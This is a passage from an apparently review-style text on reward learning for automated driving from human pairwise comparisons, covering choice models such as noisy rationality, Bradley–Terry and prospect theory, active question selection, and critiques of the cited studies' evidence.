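Sometimes no single feature explains a preference, so the researchers also let simulated users answer "I don't know" to the follow-up. Users did this when every feature had a chance between about 8% and 21%. In a test with one set of true weights, the robot gave nearly correct weights a probability of 0.8 after 40 questions with this option, up from 0.6 without it. But when the robot also took these answers into account in choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.23, even though its model of the user was more accurate. The researchers suspect that volume removal caused the drop,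 which seems plausible because that rule also favours identical trajectories.

Ten students with at least a year of driving experience then tried both methods. Each answered 20 comparison questions without a follow-up and 20 with one, and the robot learned one set of weights from each series. The students chose between the best trajectories for the two sets of weights in ten new situations. They picked the one based on follow-up questions 74% of the time. They also rated it higher for matching what they wanted and expected, for how much they would like to ride in the car, and for combining safety and efficiency.

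This is a better test than comparing learned weights with distorted ones, because both sets came from the same person's answers and the situations were new. But 20 comparisons with follow-ups require up to 40 answers, so the method with follow-ups gave the robot more feedback. A fairer test would have given the method without follow-ups as many comparisons as people could answer in the same time. The 74% also comes from only ten people, and the robot might have learned more accurately what nearly everyone wants without learning anything about the individual.

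The students didn't seem to mind the extra work. On a seven-point scale, they rated the follow-up questions 5.8 on average for usefulness and 6.3 for helping them compare the trajectories. But passengers can only name features they understand, and *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* acknowledges that features learned by neural networks may be hard to explain.

### Asking in the middle of a drive

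In the studies above, people answered all their questions before they saw the result. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) let the car ask questions while it is driving, but only when an answer is likely to improve what it does next. They tested this on a crowded simulated highway, where the car can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. If the car is stuck behind a slower one and isn't sure how aggressive its passenger is, it might ask whether to slow down or to move right and overtake.

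Unlike the reward of a whole trajectory, the value of a single action depends on what the car does afterwards. Myers and colleagues therefore use the action's Q-value, the total reward the passenger can expect if the car takes that action now and drives as well as possible from then on. The choice model is the same logistic formula, with Q-values in place of trajectory rewards. This is demanding for the passenger, who has to foresee how a lane change will turn out.

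Before the drive, a neural network learns the Q-values for many possible passengers, with different preferences for lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. During the drive, each answer changes only the car's estimate of which of these passengers it is carrying, so the car can use the answer immediately, without retraining the network.

The car decides whether to ask a question by computing the question's value of information, which is how much the car expects the answer to improve its best action. It compares how good its best action is on average given its current belief with how good its best action would be after each possible answer. The car asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a threshold the designers chose.

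The slow-car example shows how this works if the rewards from the first table are used as Q-values. If the cautious and the hurried passenger are equally likely, following and overtaking both have an average reward of 0.365. If the car knew which passenger it had, it could always choose the better action, and the average would be 0.515. A perfectly reliable answer is therefore worth 0.15. At β = 10 the answer is worth 0.14, and at β = 1 only 0.02. With a threshold of 0.1, the car would ask in the first two cases but not at β = 1, so the assumed noise also determines whether the car asks.

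Information gain and value of information can disagree. An answer that tells the robot a lot about the weights is worth nothing here if the car would do the same thing anyway. (The formula in the paper picks the best action for each possible passenger before averaging over them, which would make every question worth exactly zero. The paper's description in words gives the sensible version.)

The calculation assumes that the car will ask no more questions during the drive, which underestimates what the car can achieve. It also averages the Q-values of possible passengers who may want very different things later on. This overestimates what the car can achieve, because it treats the car as if it would know by then which passenger it had. Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors partly cancel out, because the car will probably ask again when those passengers would disagree.

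In simulations where a program answered the questions, the method scored higher than two alternatives while asking fewer questions. One alternative asked at random moments, and the other asked whenever the car was very uncertain about the value of its best action. Both alternatives asked the passenger to choose between the two actions that seemed best.

Myers and colleagues then compared the three methods with 22 people through a website. Before driving, each person stated their preferred lane, their preferred speed between 20 and 30 metres per second, and which of the two mattered more. The researchers told them to express consistent preferences. Everyone then answered questions during five drives with each method, in random order and without knowing which method was which. The averages were:

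| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked at important moments (out of 7) | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Adapted to my preferences (out of 7) | 5.32 | 5.05 | 4.23 |
| Drove the way I wanted (out of 7) | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| Number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
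| Immediate repeats of the same question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

Participants rated the value-of-information method significantly higher than asking at random moments on all five rating scales. They rated it significantly higher than the uncertainty method only on asking at important moments. The uncertainty method was also a weak baseline because it mostly repeated the question it had just asked.

The speed and lane figures are especially useful because they compare the car's driving with preferences participants stated separately. The speed result favours value of information, but the lane result is unclear because the differences between methods are no larger than the standard error. Each figure covers only the participants who cared more about that preference.

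People who can state their preferred speed and lane in a survey could also enter them in a settings menu. The car needed about eight comparison questions to approximate what participants had already told the researchers in two survey questions. Comparison questions would be more useful for preferences that people find hard to put into numbers, such as how small a gap is too small, but this study had no separate measure of those preferences.

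The method also assumes that the passenger answers immediately. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in city traffic and suggest that the car could predict upcoming decisions and ask a little earlier. Passengers in a hurry will probably make more mistakes, so if the designers choose β for people who answer calmly at home, the car will give too much weight to rushed answers.

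### Scores for programs, ratings for people

In tests with simulated users, researchers can measure exactly how much the robot has learned because they know the true weights, but the answers come from a program. Studies with people use real answers but mostly measure whether participants like the result.

In Bıyık and Sadigh's driving simulation, the simulated user never made a mistake, although the robot's choice model allowed for mistakes. In the noisy simulations of follow-up questions, users made mistakes according to the same formula and β that the robot assumed. These simulations can show which method learns faster if people behave like the simulated users, but not whether people do, because the researchers chose the simulated behavior in advance.

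A robot can also get a high alignment score without personalising. The cautious and the hurried passenger have an alignment of only 0.48 with each other. If the robot scaled both sets of weights to the same length and learned only their average, it would score 0.86 with each passenger. But it would rate following and overtaking almost equally, even though the passengers disagree about which is better.

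In their 2024 paper, Bıyık and colleagues mention recent criticism of the alignment score and add another measure, the log-likelihood of answers that the robot hasn't seen. It is high when the learned weights make those answers probable. They computed it only for simulated users, but it would also work for real people because it doesn't require true weights.

For example, the robot could learn from 100 of a participant's 150 answers and predict the other 50. Researchers could compare these predictions with ones based on the other nine participants' weights to find out whether the robot had learned anything specific to that participant. If the participant's own weights predicted no better, one set of weights for everybody would work just as well. Researchers could also use the same data to test the choice model by checking whether people give an answer about 80% of the time when the formula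 gives it an 80% chance.

Such a test would still cover only choices made in front of a screen. Someone who watches a car from above doesn't feel it brake, and may struggle to judge how a gap would look from the passenger seat. A manoeuvre that looks efficient in the animation could be alarming in a real car. Researchers could check this by learning people's weights from animations and then taking them for rides in a car that sometimes drives by their own weights and sometimes by another person's.

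## What changes when the reward is not a weighted sum of chosen features?

In all the driving studies above, a designer wrote the list of features before anyone answered a question. If the list leaves out something the passenger cares about, the robot treats its effect on the answers as noise.

Suppose a passenger likes to go fast but hates hard braking, and the robot's features don't include braking. The robot asks 20 questions, each comparing two trajectories that differ in its features only by speed, with one two units faster. In ten of the questions, the faster car also brakes hard at the end. The passenger picks the slower car in those ten and the faster car in the other ten, and never makes a mistake. To the robot, these look like ten answers each way to the same question. The speed weight that best fits them is 0, so the robot concludes that the passenger doesn't care about speed.

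The error is worse if the faster car brakes hard in 15 of the 20 questions. With β = 1, the best-fitting speed weight is then −0.55. The robot infers that the passenger dislikes speed and picks the faster car by mistake a quarter of the time, and more questions of the same kind make it more certain of this.

The assumption of noise hides the problem. If the robot assumed a perfect chooser, opposite answers to what appears to be the same question would alert its designer, but the noisy-rationality formula can fit any mixture of answers. Showing exactly the same pair of animations again would expose the mistake, because this passenger would never change their answer, unlike one who chooses at random.

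### A feature learned from the answers

One remedy is to learn an extra feature from the answers. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, kept four hand-written features for the top-down driving simulator and added a fifth, which a small neural network computes. The network takes the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other car, and returns a number between −1 and 1 for each moment of the drive. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. A program tunes these numbers and the feature weights together so that the logistic formula gives the passenger's answers a high probability.

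Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions the robot chose for them, then 75 test questions that were the same for everyone. The researchers trained 40 networks per person on the first 70 answers and used the next 30 to pick the best five. For 14 of the 15 drivers, the extra feature improved the accuracy of the predicted test answers by 2 to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. For that driver, the learned reward also failed to produce safe driving.

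Some of what the four-feature model treated as noise was therefore preference. It is less clear whether the network learned any feature that was missing from the list. Most of the learned features again reflected speed, heading and collision avoidance, but with different shapes. For example, one driver's learned feature had a sharp peak where the car pointed straight down the road, while the hand-written heading feature falls off gently. The printed lane-keeping formula rewards the car for leaving its lane. This is probably a misprint, but if the program contained the same error, some of the improvement would come from correcting it.

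The network could not have learned about gentle braking, because it scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. Two drives that pass through the same states in a different order get the same total. Its input also didn't show whether the other car was in front or behind, only the distance between the two cars. When the researchers added an input for this, one driver turned out to prefer being ahead. So the designer no longer has to write every feature but still decides what information the network gets.

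Katz and colleagues also looked for differences between people. With the hand-written features alone, the best trajectories for the 15 drivers were almost identical, except for one driver who had often chosen cars that drove backwards. With the learned feature, the trajectories varied. The researchers take this as a sign of better personalisation, but some of the variation may be accidental, because a network with about 600 adjustable numbers can fit 70 answers in many ways. Everyone answered the same test questions, so the researchers could easily have checked this by predicting each driver's answers with the features learned from the other drivers. If those features had worked as well as the driver's own, the network would have improved the model of drivers in general, but not of individual drivers.

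Choosing questions by information gain can produce unrealistic options. One such question asked people to choose between a car that repeatedly hit another car and a car that left the road and reversed. Katz and colleagues also avoided this problem by showing the best trajectories for two likely but different sets of weights. Realistic manoeuvres probably give people a better chance to express fine distinctions.

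### Rewards that only have to be smooth

A weighted sum also restricts how each feature can affect the reward. If speed is a feature, going faster always raises the reward or always lowers it, unless the designer builds the ideal speed into the feature. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) keep a short list of features but let the reward be any smooth function of them. The reward can then rise up to a preferred speed and fall above it, and the ideal following distance can depend on the speed.

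Their prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any answers, the expected reward is 0 everywhere, and a formula specifies how closely the rewards of two trajectories are related:

covariance of R(A) and R(B) = exp(−θ × d²) − correction

Here d is the distance between the two trajectories' features, and the designer chooses θ. The correction fixes the reward of one reference trajectory at 0, without loss of generality, because answers depend only on differences in reward. Far from the reference, the correction is negligible. There, with θ = 1, the rewards of two trajectories have a correlation of 0.78 at a distance of half a unit, 0.37 at one unit, and 0.02 at two units.

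The Gaussian process assumes that the reward is smooth, meaning that similar trajectories have similar rewards. An answer therefore provides a lot of information about trajectories near the two on the screen and almost none about distant ones. Under a weighted sum, every answer provides some information about the whole range of trajectories. The Gaussian process is therefore more flexible, but it needs more answers when there are many features.

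The choice model is the random-utility formula with bell-curve errors, which statisticians call probit:

P(A is the answer) = Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 × σ))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and σ plays the role of 1/β. This formula simplifies the calculations, because averaging Φ over a bell-shaped belief gives Φ of another number. After an answer, the belief is no longer exactly bell-shaped, so the program replaces it with a bell curve that has the same peak and the same curvature at that peak.

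The prior gives rewards a standard deviation of at most 1, which limits their size, though less strictly than the unit ball does. Once the designer has picked σ, the prior may therefore make very reliable passengers improbable before they answer any questions.

The robot chooses questions by information gain, so the assumed noise again affects how much a question is worth. For two trajectories that are far from each other and from the reference, the first question is worth 0.28 bits if σ is 1 and 0.90 bits if σ is 0.1. (The approximation as printed would give 0.41 bits in the first case, because it subtracts too little for the passenger's own uncertainty.)

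The driving results come from simulated users. In the journal version, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), the researchers gave these users either a weighted sum or a random quadratic function as their true reward and asked them up to 200 questions. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than a weighted sum did. When the true reward was a weighted sum, the Gaussian process did about as well in driving but worse in a swimming task with ten features. Each comparison used only five runs, and the users made errors according to the same probit formula that the robot assumed.

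In the driving task, choosing a question took 83 seconds on average, even from a ready-made set of 1,000 trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues also tried a faster version for cases where the robot only needs to find one good trajectory. One of the two options is always the robot's current best guess, so it searches only for the other, which takes 0.12 seconds. The faster version found good driving sooner, but the slower one eventually came closer to the best trajectory.

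The only human participants were ten people who taught a robot arm to play mini-golf. After 15 questions, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of their answers to new questions, compared with 62% for a weighted sum. But the researchers designed the game so that a weighted sum could never favour the middle targets, so the result is little evidence about driving. A smooth reward also can't make up for missing features, because two trajectories with the same features get the same reward, no matter how differently they brake.

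### A neural network sets its own noise level

The most flexible approach is to let a neural network compute the whole reward. Bıyık and colleagues note that such networks typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. The usual way to train them is to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, which for each answer is

loss = log(1 + exp(−D))

D is the reward of the chosen trajectory minus the reward of the rejected one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability under the logistic formula with β = 1, so the choice model hasn't changed. But the prior is gone, so nothing constrains the size of the network's rewards the way the unit ball or the Gaussian process's standard deviation did.

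Suppose a network can give the chosen trajectory the higher reward in every pair it has seen. Then it can always lower the loss by making the difference larger:

| Reward difference D | Predicted chance of the answer | Loss | Push towards a larger D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + exp(D)) as D grows. This rate shrinks but never reaches zero, so no finite set of rewards is best. If a program started at D = 0 and added the rate to D at every step, D would be about 7 after a thousand steps and about 14 after a million. The estimated noise in people's answers therefore depends on how long the network is trained.

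Contradictory answers to the same question stop the learned reward difference from growing. If someone answers the same question ten times and picks A over B eight times, the average loss is lowest when A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's, which gives A a predicted probability of 80%. But if the ten answers concern ten different pairs, a sufficiently flexible network can also fit the two unusual answers, and so learn a mistake as a strong preference.

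Programmers can limit the problem by stopping training when the loss on withheld answers begins to rise. The noise level will then roughly fit those answers. A wrong noise level sometimes hardly matters, because multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change which trajectory is best. But it does matter if the robot uses the predicted probabilities to choose its questions, or if the designer adds a safety penalty of fixed size to the learned reward.

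In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use a network to score how dangerous a traffic situation is. They note that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves the absolute scale of the scores undetermined, so they tie the scores just before an impact to a fixed high value and penalise earlier moments that score too close to it. On recordings from 100 instrumented cars, the score gave warnings 4.3 seconds ahead on average, compared with 3.5 seconds for the best existing measure at the same minimum precision.

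A program, not people, made the comparisons in this work. It was based on assumptions, for example that a moment closer to a crash is more dangerous than an earlier one, and that a smaller gap is more dangerous than a larger one. So the formula is useful for turning an ordering into a score, but the result is not evidence about how people choose.

The opposite problem appears when the reward is too simple to fit the data. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues at Sony AI (2026) trained cars in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They labelled 1,429 pairs of drives, always preferring the one with the faster lap time. From these labels, a program learned only the weight for progress along the track, with the rest of the reward fixed. The Bradley–Terry loss gave a weight of 0.5, half the game agent's default, and the resulting cars were slower than those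 trained with the default reward.

The researchers explain that the weight stayed low because the model could not get some pairs right. Lap times contain no human error, so the conflict must come from what the model could not express, which is the same missing-feature problem that can arise with a passenger's answers.

Muslimani and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with a bounded one, 1 − tanh(αD), where D is the reward difference and α sets how sharply the loss responds to it. Suppose three answers favour more progress, by one unit each, and a fourth favours less progress, by three units. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the weight on progress is 0, because the fourth answer cancels the other three. With α = 1, the bounded loss keeps falling as the weight grows, because it hardly changes for an answer that the model already gets badly wrong.

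In the game, this raised the weight to 7.0 and cut the average lap from 277.7 to 270.7 seconds. The researchers also labelled 118 pairs by measures such as collisions and off-track driving, and used them to learn aggressive and timid driving. The two kinds of car behaved very differently. But in the paper's three tasks with human labels, none of them about driving, the bounded loss was not significantly better.

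Ignoring large disagreements is sensible if they are mistakes, but in a passenger's answers they may be the best sign of a missing feature. For example, someone who rejects a trajectory that looks excellent on every listed feature may have noticed a near miss. The bounded loss also doesn't assign probabilities to answers, so the robot can't use it to calculate information gain.

### Who judged the driving?

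Some recent driving systems use much larger sets of judgements than the simulator studies, but few of these sets come from people choosing between two trajectories.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tune a trajectory-generating network towards a particular driving style, such as aggressive. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, train a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to pick the better of two trajectories. *WOD-E2E* (2025) presents human ratings of trajectories in difficult scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses a vision-language model to compare racing agents. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, train a car to choose what to do when it can't avoid a collision.

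| Work | Who judged | What they judged | Bradley–Terry formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Human annotators | Recorded human driving in the desired style | Not used |
| Song and colleagues, test set | The main author | 1,166 pairs | Not used |
| Song and colleagues, training set | A fixed rule and GPT-5 | 4,564 pairs | Not used |
| *WOD-E2E* | Trained raters | Three trajectories in each of 1,984 scenes | Not used |
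| *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* | A vision-language model | Every pair of agents in each round | Assumed |
| Mbrice and colleagues | Two people from a college population | Pairs from 200 collision scenarios | Assumed |

Only Mbrice and colleagues applied the formula to human comparisons of driving. They asked raters which of two trajectories was more ethically appropriate and trained a reward network on the answers. Before using the learned reward, they rescaled it to a standard spread, clipped it to between −3 and 3, and mixed it with hand-written safety rules. The rescaling removed whatever the network had learned about how consistent the raters were.

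The trained car agreed with the choice that minimised casualties in 42.5% of the test scenarios. In about half, it chose self-sacrifice instead, and the researchers suggest that this method learns ethics "as humans live it". Two raters and 40 test scenarios are limited evidence for that conclusion. The car did much better when the researchers removed the human feedback, which suggests that the departures came from the reward-learning stage. But a poorly fitted reward network could produce the same result even if the raters had wanted fewer casualties. A more direct test would measure how often the network correctly predicts the raters' choices in comparisons it wasn't trained on.

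The Gran Turismo work uses the formula only to rank the agents. If one agent wins all its comparisons, the best estimate of its strength is infinite, for the same reason that rewards grow without limit in the table above. This does no harm, because the system only has to identify the top-ranked agent.

Li and colleagues use the term "human feedback" for something closer to imitation. Their program generates several trajectories for a scene and rewards each one for being close to what a human driver of the desired style did. It then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its spread, so the scale of the reward cancels. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) builds its preference examples from scores, and it also stays close to human driving by considering only the quarter of candidates nearest to an expert's trajectory.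 Both methods avoid the choice model, but they bring back the problem Basu and colleagues found, which is that people don't always want to be driven the way a person drives.

Song and colleagues compared trajectories directly, pairing a human driver's actual trajectory with an alternative that a rule-based score might favour, for example because it stays in the lane behind a stopped car. The author who judged the test pairs chose the human trajectory in 92% of the pairs that involved a trade-off between lane keeping and progress, and in 60% of those that differed only in progress. For training, the researchers therefore labelled the human trajectory as better in every trade-off pair and had GPT-5, which agreed with the author 82% of the time, label the progress-only pairs.

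The trained model agreed with the author on 76% of the test pairs. Always choosing the human trajectory would have matched the author on 78%, although the model isn't told which trajectory is the human one. The labels thus mix one expert's opinion, a language model's imitation of it, and a general preference for what human drivers do.

The author also discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. *DriveJudge* (2026) removes more of them, such as pairs in which one car creeps forward, the other stays still, and both are safe. It argues that forcing a choice between equally good trajectories adds noise. Removing these pairs makes the benchmark cleaner, but it's a bad way to prepare data for the Bradley–Terry loss. Mixed answers to close pairs keep the reward differences small. Without them, the network is trained only on clear cases, and nothing pushes it to score any two trajectories about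 the same. Asking several people about each close pair, or letting them answer "about equal", would keep that information.

In the Waymo dataset, raters picked three different trajectories per scene and scored them from 0 to 10 on five dimensions. According to *NoRD* (2026), which uses the dataset, 479 validation scenes and 1,505 test scenes have these ratings. Song and colleagues object that there is no public explanation of how a 7 differs from an 8. Even so, the ratings could help test the choice model without a list of features or a neural network. Researchers could show other people pairs of the rated trajectories, repeating each pair several times, and check whether their choices become more one-sided as the gap between the ratings grows, and whether this increase follows the logistic curve.

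## Do people choose in ways the model cannot describe?

People's choices could violate the model in other ways even if they become more one-sided as the reward gap grows, as the logistic curve predicts. Noisy rationality ignores how similar the options are and never gives the worse of two options more than a 50% chance of being chosen. It also assumes that every answer comes from the same weights, and that people judge a trajectory by the reward they can see in it. Researchers have questioned all of these assumptions, and most of their alternatives keep the exponential formula but change its inputs.

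### Adding a second way to overtake

Suppose a driver behind the slow car likes staying and overtaking equally, so the formula gives each a 50% chance. If we add a second overtake that starts half a second later but is otherwise the same, all three options have the same reward, so the chance of staying drops from 50% to 33%. With 99 slightly different overtakes it drops to 1%, although the driver likes staying as much as before.

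The problem follows from Luce's axiom, and economists noticed it long ago. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that it matters more in robotics, because trajectories are continuous and almost every manoeuvre has many near copies. Some manoeuvres have fewer than others, such as squeezing between two nearby obstacles.

Their model divides each option's exponential by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

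P(A) ∝ exp(β R(A)) / Σ s(A, X)

The sum runs over all options X, including A itself. The similarity s is 1 for two trajectories with identical features and falls towards 0 along a bell curve as their features move apart. If staying is unlike either overtake, the result depends on how similar the overtakes are to each other:

| Similarity of the two overtakes | Stay | Each overtake |
|---|---|---|
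| 0 (noisy rationality) | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 29% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |

The designer also needs a width for the bell curve, which determines how different two trajectories must be to count as separate options. Bobu and colleagues choose it automatically, by finding the one that best fits the spread of a sample of trajectories. As printed, their rule would always pick a width of zero because each trajectory counts as a perfect match for itself, and a width of zero turns the model back into noisy rationality. Presumably the program leaves each trajectory out of its own sum.

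In an online experiment, 77 people chose a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group could go left or right by equally long routes, and 47.5% went left. The other group had two more routes on the right, similar to the first one there. Noisy rationality predicts that the share going left would fall to 23%, while the similarity model predicts no change. The actual share was 41%, which differs significantly from the first prediction (p < .05) but not from the second.

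The evidence is a little weaker than this suggests. The second group had only 37 people, and the test treats the first group's 47.5% as exact, although that group had only 40 people. Allowing for the uncertainty in both groups raises the p-value for noisy rationality to about .08. The similarity model still fits better, but neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand routes over the other two.

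Crowding can badly distort what a robot learns from a demonstration. Suppose a driver can stay in one way or overtake in 99 nearly identical ways, and the robot wants to know whether this driver is indifferent or prefers overtaking by one unit of reward. With β = 1, the two models give:

| | Chance if indifferent | Chance if the driver prefers overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Overtakes, noisy rationality | 99% | 99.6% |
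| Overtakes, similarity model | 50% | 73% |
| Stays, noisy rationality | 1% | 0.4% |
| Stays, similarity model | 50% | 27% |

Under noisy rationality, the robot learns almost nothing when the driver overtakes, because even an indifferent driver would nearly always overtake. If the driver stays, the odds that the driver is indifferent rise by a factor of 2.7, compared with 1.9 under the similarity model. So the robot learns too little from demonstrations in crowded regions and too much from those in sparse ones.

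Questions with two options don't have this problem. The sums for A and B are both 1 + s(A, B), so the divisions cancel and leave the ordinary logistic formula. The correction starts to matter with three options, for example if the robot asks a passenger to pick the best of three animations and two of them look alike.

Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. Nobody knew the true weights, so the researchers measured how consistent each model's conclusions were. A robot arm has too many possible trajectories to list, so the program compares each demonstration with a random sample of them, and ideally its conclusions shouldn't depend on the sample. In the laptop task, the similarity model was more consistent when the program had one demonstration and samples of up to 100 trajectories. With samples of 300 or more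 there was no difference, and when the program pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the similarity model was less consistent. Consistent conclusions can be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show which model learns the right preferences.

A robot that asks only two-option questions can therefore keep the simple formula. If it also learns from demonstrations, there is good reason to correct for similarity, as long as its features capture which manoeuvres people consider similar.

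### A yellow light and a late rental car

Most people would rather have $100 for certain than an 80% chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show a limit of noisy rationality. If reward is money and people judge a gamble by its expected reward, the model predicts that they will choose the certain $100 less than half the time for every β above 0. Lowering β to model a noisier person only brings the predicted probability closer to 50%.

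Their alternative is cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people misperceive both rewards and probabilities. A reward R feels like

Rᵃ for gains, and −k × (−R)ᵇ for losses

With a and b below 1, the difference between losing $500 and $510 feels smaller than the difference between losing $10 and $20. With k above 1, losses count for more than equal gains. A probability p feels like

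pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c)

with one value of c for gains and another for losses. When c is below 1, small probabilities feel larger than they are and large ones feel smaller. Kwon and colleagues rescale the perceived probabilities to add up to 1, compute the expected reward as the person perceives it, and put the result into the usual exponential formula.

Suppose a driver approaches a yellow light. Stopping means a certain late fee of $40, and accelerating means a 5% chance of a $500 ticket. With c = 0.7, the 5% feels like 11%. If the model leaves the dollar amounts undistorted and β is 0.05 per dollar, the predictions are:

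| | Accelerate | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −$25 | −$40 |
| Chance, noisy rationality | 68% | 32% |
| Perceived expected reward | −$56 | −$40 |
| Chance, prospect theory | 31% | 69% |

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine a similar situation, in which they were returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. If they ran a red light, they would pay a $500 ticket, and if they stopped, they would pay a late-return fine. The light turned red in either 95% or 5% of cases. The researchers also varied how much people knew about this probability and whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide.

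In every condition, most participants chose to stop. Stopping was the better choice when the light usually turned red, but the worse one when it rarely did. When the light usually turned red, noisy rationality and prospect theory fitted the answers about equally well (p = .67). When it rarely did, prospect theory fitted much better (p < .001), because noisy rationality could not assign the higher probability to stopping. When one option was far better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time, so the bias seems to matter mainly for close decisions.

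The p-value is weak evidence about people in general because its degrees of freedom match the number of random draws of the models' parameters, not the number of participants. A similar test in the same paper had 50 participants but only 29 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the 30 draws the researchers took. The test therefore shows that the fitting program got a similar result each time.

Another concern is that prospect theory is more flexible, with six adjustable parameters here compared with one for noisy rationality. Because there are only two possible actions, the answers to one version of the question reduce to a single number, the share of people who stopped. The researchers seem to have fitted the models separately to different situations, since the curves for perceived reward and probability differ between the high-risk and low-risk cases. A model with six parameters can match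 one share almost automatically. It would be more convincing to learn the parameters from some situations and predict people's choices in others. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model can overfit when there isn't much data.

Also, stopping is a mistake only if money is all that matters to the participant. They might dislike running red lights because it is illegal, or because they picture a crash. Their choice would then be perfectly rational under a reward function with one more feature. The robot would need to determine which explanation is right to predict what the same person would do at different odds.

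A second task, in which people and a robot arm stacked cups together, provides better evidence that the model is useful. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Ten people built towers in the laboratory and chose the stable one in 75% of trials. A robot that predicted this got in their way less, and they finished faster (p < .05). But the stable tower was worth only one point less on average, so people lost little by choosing it.

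The simple model is defensible for comparison questions about driving, because the animations show what happens and leave no probabilities to misjudge. A passenger may still think about what *could* have happened during a close pass, but the robot can treat that as a stronger dislike of closeness. If the passenger wants a car that is as cautious as they are, that dislike is probably the right thing to learn. Prospect theory is more useful for predicting other drivers, though it needs care there too. A car waiting to turn left at the rental driver's light would be right to predict that most drivers will stop, but turning in front of one who doesn't is far worse than waiting unnecessarily.

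### The same passenger in another mood

A passenger who is usually happy to follow slow cars may become impatient after someone cuts in front. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, model such changes by giving each person two sets of weights, one for each mode, such as calm and impatient. Within a mode, the person answers by the usual formula. What the person has just experienced determines how likely each mode is:

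P(mode j) = exp(uⱼ · φ) / Σ exp(uₘ · φ)

Here φ stands for the features of the previous trajectory, and the numbers uⱼ measure how strongly each feature pushes the person into mode j. The robot has to learn these numbers as well as both sets of weights.

The cautious and hurried passengers from the slow-car question show how this differs from noise if we treat them as two moods of one person. With β = 10, this person overtakes 5% of the time when calm and 95% of the time when impatient. If they are in each mood half the time, they overtake in half of all questions, and a robot with a single set of weights concludes that they don't care whether they overtake. But if the chance of impatience is 80% after another car has cut in and 20% otherwise, they overtake 77% of the time after a cut-in and 23% of the time otherwise. The robot can detect this difference only if it has a record of what happened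 before each question.

The researchers' hierarchical questions supply this history. Each begins with a short clip, for example of a white car merging aggressively, which the person only watches. The person then chooses between two continuations of the clip, and then between two continuations of the one they picked. The robot calculates the probability of the two answers by summing over every possible sequence of moods.

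This takes many questions. In the driving simulations, the learning plots run to 600 hierarchical questions with perfect simulated users and 2,000 with noisy ones, and each question contains two comparisons. Summing over moods also removes the log-concavity that makes sampling easy with a single set of weights, so the belief can have several peaks.

Ten people then tried the method. Their learned weights for the two modes were nearly the same, and the average reward under the two sets differed by 6 to 12%, depending on the person. Participants rated trajectories planned with the learned weights highly and those planned with distorted weights lower, but which mode's trajectory they preferred did not depend significantly on their mode.

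Basu and colleagues suggest two plausible explanations: most of the questions went into learning to drive legally, and the simulator wasn't realistic enough to make anyone angry. The shared starting belief may also be a reason, as in Sadigh's study. The researchers had learned it from 50 hierarchical questions, and the two modes may already have been similar in it. The study is therefore only weak evidence against changing moods, and no evidence for them.

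A single set of weights is the better default until someone finds clear differences between moods. It has fewer numbers to learn, and the features already allow behaviour to change with the situation. Designers who suspect a particular trigger could easily test it by asking the same comparison question after a calm clip and after an annoying one.

### Answers from people who disagree

If a company pools its passengers' answers to train one reward function, their disagreements look like noise, as the taxi drivers' did. Suppose 70 out of 100 passengers always prefer to overtake and 30 always prefer to stay. With β = 1, the formula fits these answers best if the reward for overtaking is 0.85 higher than the reward for staying. This describes a person with a mild preference who picks the worse option 30% of the time, which is not true of any of the 100 passengers. The car would overtake for everyone,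 including the 30 who prefer to stay.

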